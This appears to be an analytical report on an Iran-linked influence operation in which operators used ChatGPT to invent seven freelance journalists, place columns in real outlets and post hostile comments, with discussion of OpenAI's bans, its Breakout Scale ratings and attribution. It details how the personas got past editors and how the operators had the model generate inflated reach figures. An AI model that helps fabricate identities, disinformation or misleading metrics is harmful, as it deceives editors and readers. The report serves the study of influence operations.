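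The seven personas were Ericka Feusier, Sophia Gonzalez, Michael Harrison, Ervin B. Hoskins, Alice Johnson, Noah Lamington and Jenny Williams. Most claimed to be American, while Lamington supposedly lived in New Zealand. Their biographies generally described them as freelance writers or commentators interested in international affairs, human rights and conflict. Freelance status was a practical choice, because a freelancer has no employer for an editor to call. The operators had ChatGPT write Harrison's professional biography and gave him profiles on Medium, X and Facebook.

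### Ervin B. Hoskins

The Hoskins persona was an American freelance writer with accounts on X, Facebook, Instagram and Threads. An editor who searched for the name would have found earlier articles and matching profiles, all created by the same people, that seemed to confirm one another.

A closer look at the accounts would have raised doubts. Mina reports that the platforms' transparency information, which shows where an account is active, pointed to Iran. According to Сизов, OpenAI's online tool for recognising images made with its own software also identified the author photograph beside one of Hoskins's columns as AI-generated.

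Hoskins posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American news site, and wrote for Middle East Monitor, a publication based in Britain. His author page there, *Ervin Hoskins* (2026), is dated 29 April. On 22 September the Port St. Joe Star, a small weekly newspaper in Florida, published a column under his name warning that Americans would keep paying for the war after the fighting ended.

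The Washington Post found, as Mina recounts, that David Adlerstein, the Star's publisher, had received the column from PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the paper with material for years. He found it thoughtful and suitable for his readers. He trusted PeaceVoice enough not to check the author's identity himself, so the persona had to convince only PeaceVoice.

OpenAI's bans did not stop publication. The company had banned all the accounts by August 2026, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026), but the Star published Hoskins's column in late September and the latest article that OpenAI found appeared in October. Editors may have had some of these pieces since the summer. The operators may also have switched to another model or carried on without one. So OpenAI's link between Hoskins and the banned accounts does not prove that ChatGPT helped with this column.

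OpenAI published its report more than five weeks after the end of August. The company gave information about the network to the relevant authorities, but PeaceVoice said it had been unaware of the deception. If OpenAI could have warned editors privately without compromising its investigation, the warning might have kept the column out of the Star.

### Which outlets, and how many

OpenAI did not name the publications, and news reports disagree on how many there were, though all cite the company. Antoniuk and Iran Journal report about a dozen, and Mina more than a dozen. Radio Farda, the Persian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, gives exactly 12 in *گزارش اوپن‌ای‌آی از شبکه‌ای با منشأ ایران*. Сизов gives at least 20. About a dozen is better supported. Сизов does not explain the higher figure, which may include sites that only reprinted articles.

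The total of almost 100 articles probably includes some texts more than once, because it covers articles that outlets "published or syndicated".

Middle East Monitor ran at least 21 articles by four of the seven authors, according to an NBC News count that NPR cites. That is more than a fifth of the total, so the operation's success was less broad than the overall numbers suggest. An outlet that has accepted one contributor may be easier to approach with a second, especially if the new writer covers the same subjects in a similar style. Middle East Monitor did not respond to NPR's request for comment, and it took down the author pages. The site therefore no longer presents the personas as real writers, but outsiders will find it harder to study what the operation published there.

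Daily Kos told NPR that its community section is separate from its staff reporting. Anyone can sign up and post there, and staff do not review posts before publication. The section's rules forbid "pretending to be someone you're not", but Hoskins's posts were still online when NPR published its story on 8 October.

PeaceVoice responded by tightening its rules on AI-generated submissions, which addresses only part of the problem. Hoskins was an invented person, and a rule about AI would not have caught him if someone in Iran had written the column without AI. A short video call, or a request for the name of an editor who had worked with him, would have tested his identity more directly.

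### Comments in English and Persian

The same ChatGPT accounts generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian. According to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026), the comments cast Iran as a victim standing up to pressure, the United States as the aggressor, and Israel as an unreliable ally. The operation's accounts often posted them minutes apart.

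Iran Journal reports more than two dozen series of hostile replies in Persian to posts by Iran International, a Persian-language television channel based in Britain. These replies had a different audience from the articles in the Port St. Joe Star, whose readers would probably never see them. The operators may have wanted to discredit the channel or make its followers think that hostility to it was common.

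Few people responded. Most comments drew no more than a handful of likes, and many of those came from the operation's own accounts.

The operators' internal reports made the results look better. The operators had ChatGPT prepare figures that measured success by views of the posts they had commented on, instead of views of the comments themselves. If the operation left ten replies under a broadcaster's post with 200,000 views, this method would count an audience of 200,000, even if hardly anyone scrolled down to the replies. OpenAI called the figures misleading.

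### Category 4 for the articles, Category 2 for the comments

On the Breakout Scale, OpenAI placed the operation's articles in Category 4, for content that gets beyond social media and into established outlets, and its comments in Category 2. The separate ratings are useful because a single rating based on the articles' success would have hidden the comments' failure.

The Daily Kos posts add little to the case for Category 4. No editor chose to publish them, so they are more like social network posts than newspaper articles, although a reader who arrives through a shared link may not notice the difference. The rating does not depend on them, because Adlerstein chose to print the column in the Star and Middle East Monitor ran articles by four of the personas. A breakdown of the articles by outlet would show how many went through an editor.

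Even where an editor did choose the article, a Category 4 rating is weak evidence that readers took an interest in it. A false story that begins on social media normally has to attract some attention before a newspaper repeats it, but an opinion column that an operator emails to an editor can enter the scale at Category 4 before any member of the public has seen it.

OpenAI gave some indication of the potential audience by reporting that some outlets promoted the articles on their own social media pages. One of these outlets, which OpenAI did not name, had nearly two million Facebook followers in August 2026. According to Сизов, Daily Kos and Middle East Monitor together have more than three million Facebook followers, so one of them could be that outlet.

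The follower count is weak evidence of readership. Facebook does not show every post to all of a page's followers, and many people who see a link never open it. Like the operators' own statistics, the count measures the audience of the host rather than of the material. It is still somewhat better evidence than the view count of a post above a hostile reply, since the outlet itself recommended the article to its followers. Page views or clicks on the Facebook post would measure readership directly, but the outlets hold those figures.

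### A firm for hire, without a name

OpenAI bases its case for an Iranian origin on the accounts' apparent locations and the Persian prompts. Location data from Hoskins's social media accounts support that case, and they are more useful than another clue from ChatGPT because they come from other companies. The operators apparently disguised their location more carefully from OpenAI than from the social networks.

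Iran Journal offers a second piece of outside support. It reports that the name Michael Harrison had already come up in March 2026, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign to influence public opinion. If Meta found the same persona through its own records, two companies have independently connected him to Iran. Many real people must share that name, so the strength of this evidence depends on whether the profiles match. The operation's articles continued to appear for another seven months after Meta acted.

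OpenAI was much less certain about who ran it. According to NPR, the company wrote that the activity "appeared consistent with" the work of a commercial firm that runs influence campaigns for paying clients, but it could not say which firm. Iran Journal says the methods resembled those of such firms. The operators' output also fits this description, since a public relations agency might sell a client the same combination of opinion articles, comments in two languages and reports on results. A contractor also has an obvious motive to present flattering figures to its client.

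State employees also have a motive to exaggerate their results, though. In the Russian operation "Dark Clark", the operators wrote reports for an unknown superior and took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Inflated statistics are therefore poor evidence that a commercial firm ran Bogus Bylines. The range of work is only slightly better evidence, because government propaganda offices also write articles and comments.

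The hypothesis also doesn't identify the client. A private firm in Iran could have been working for a state body, a political group or a business, and its chat logs would not necessarily show which.

Some news reports made the attribution sound firmer than it was. Сизов changed "appeared consistent with" to "probably". The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) presented the case as an example of how state actors exploit AI. The headline of The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI* attributed the fake journalists to "Iran" and called their articles "hoaxes". Mina was more careful, noting that the arguments in the articles were not necessarily false.

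Antoniuk, NPR, Iran Journal and Mina do not report any tie between Bogus Bylines and IUVM or Storm-2035. When OpenAI found a tie between those two earlier operations in February 2025, it named both and the websites that connected them. Bogus Bylines shares some features with the earlier cases, such as batches of comments written from Persian prompts, but these features are too common to indicate a shared operator.

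Iranian campaigns may also be largely unrelated to one another. In September 2026 Anthropic described several Iran-related operations that used its Claude models. In one, Mina writes, an operator gave Claude about 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist and told it to imitate his writing. The operator then used the results in conversations with people who, according to Anthropic, did not know the activist was being impersonated. In other cases, state-aligned organisations disguised the source of political material, and security-linked operators tried to identify the people behind anonymous accounts. Mina found no evidence that these activities and Bogus Bylines formed a single operation, and some of the groups were political adversaries.

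### What the model added

Darren Linvill, one of the Clemson researchers who had earlier connected IUVM to Storm-2035's websites, told NPR that AI was valuable to the Iranian operators "above and beyond just being a shortcut" because it helped them produce language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thinks an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years ago.

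IUVM's history supports his view, since its own articles in 2020 were in clumsy English that an editor would have noticed at once. Larger newsrooms have also accepted articles that were probably machine-written. In 2025, Business Insider and Wired removed pieces by "Margaux Blanchard", apparently another invented author, although it was unclear who was behind them.

OpenAI put more emphasis on continuity, writing that the Russian and Iranian operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and used AI to make some of the work easier. But according to The Jerusalem Post, it also said that AI gave malicious actors greater scale, efficiency, linguistic fluency and editorial ability.

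The two views are compatible. Inventing a journalist and writing to editors under that name is an old method that does not require a language model, but it does require someone who can write publishable English and knows what editors want. ChatGPT could supply much of that skill to people who worked in Persian, so more people could now use the method.

The model's effect in this case is harder to establish. Linvill's argument is strongest if the original drafts were poor and editors would have rejected them. If the drafts were already good, ChatGPT mainly saved the operators time. Comparing the drafts before and after revision would help, as would knowing how many pitches failed. If the operators published a hundred articles from 150 pitches, the writing was probably persuasive, but if they needed 5,000 pitches, they probably just kept trying until somebody accepted.

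Fluent English helped get Hoskins into the Star, but PeaceVoice's reputation mattered at least as much, because Adlerstein relied on it when he decided not to check the author. Bogus Bylines still complicates Nimmo's 2024 argument that AI helps with writing but not with finding an audience, because here the writing helped the operators find one.

### Real outlets compared with fake accounts

After exposing 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, OpenAI concluded that operations that get their content into real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake social media accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI rated Dark Clark, whose false stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, Category 5, the highest rating it had given any operation.

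The pattern is plausible because a newspaper has regular readers and a reputation that a new account on X lacks. When Storm-2035 returned in 2025, a typical post from its fake accounts drew only a few hundred views.

However, part of the pattern comes from how OpenAI measures reach. The Breakout Scale ignores audience size, so an operation that places an article will usually outrank one that stays on social networks. A fairer comparison would count the people who read each article or saw each post. The 30 operations also don't include any network of fake accounts that built a large following without using ChatGPT.

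Bogus Bylines allows a closer comparison of comments and articles, since the same operators tried both during the same campaign. The comments clearly failed, while some editors at least accepted the articles. But OpenAI judged the comments by the reactions they received and the articles by where they appeared. Until an outlet releases its readership figures, it remains possible that many of the articles had few readers too.

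Placing articles in real publications is not specific to Iran either. OpenAI's *Operation "Sponsored Discontent"* (February 2025) described ChatGPT accounts of likely Chinese origin that generated long articles in Spanish, which news sites in Latin America then published. Almost all the sites credited the articles to an individual, and some connected that person to a named Chinese company. These credits gave investigators a lead that the seven invented freelancers did not.
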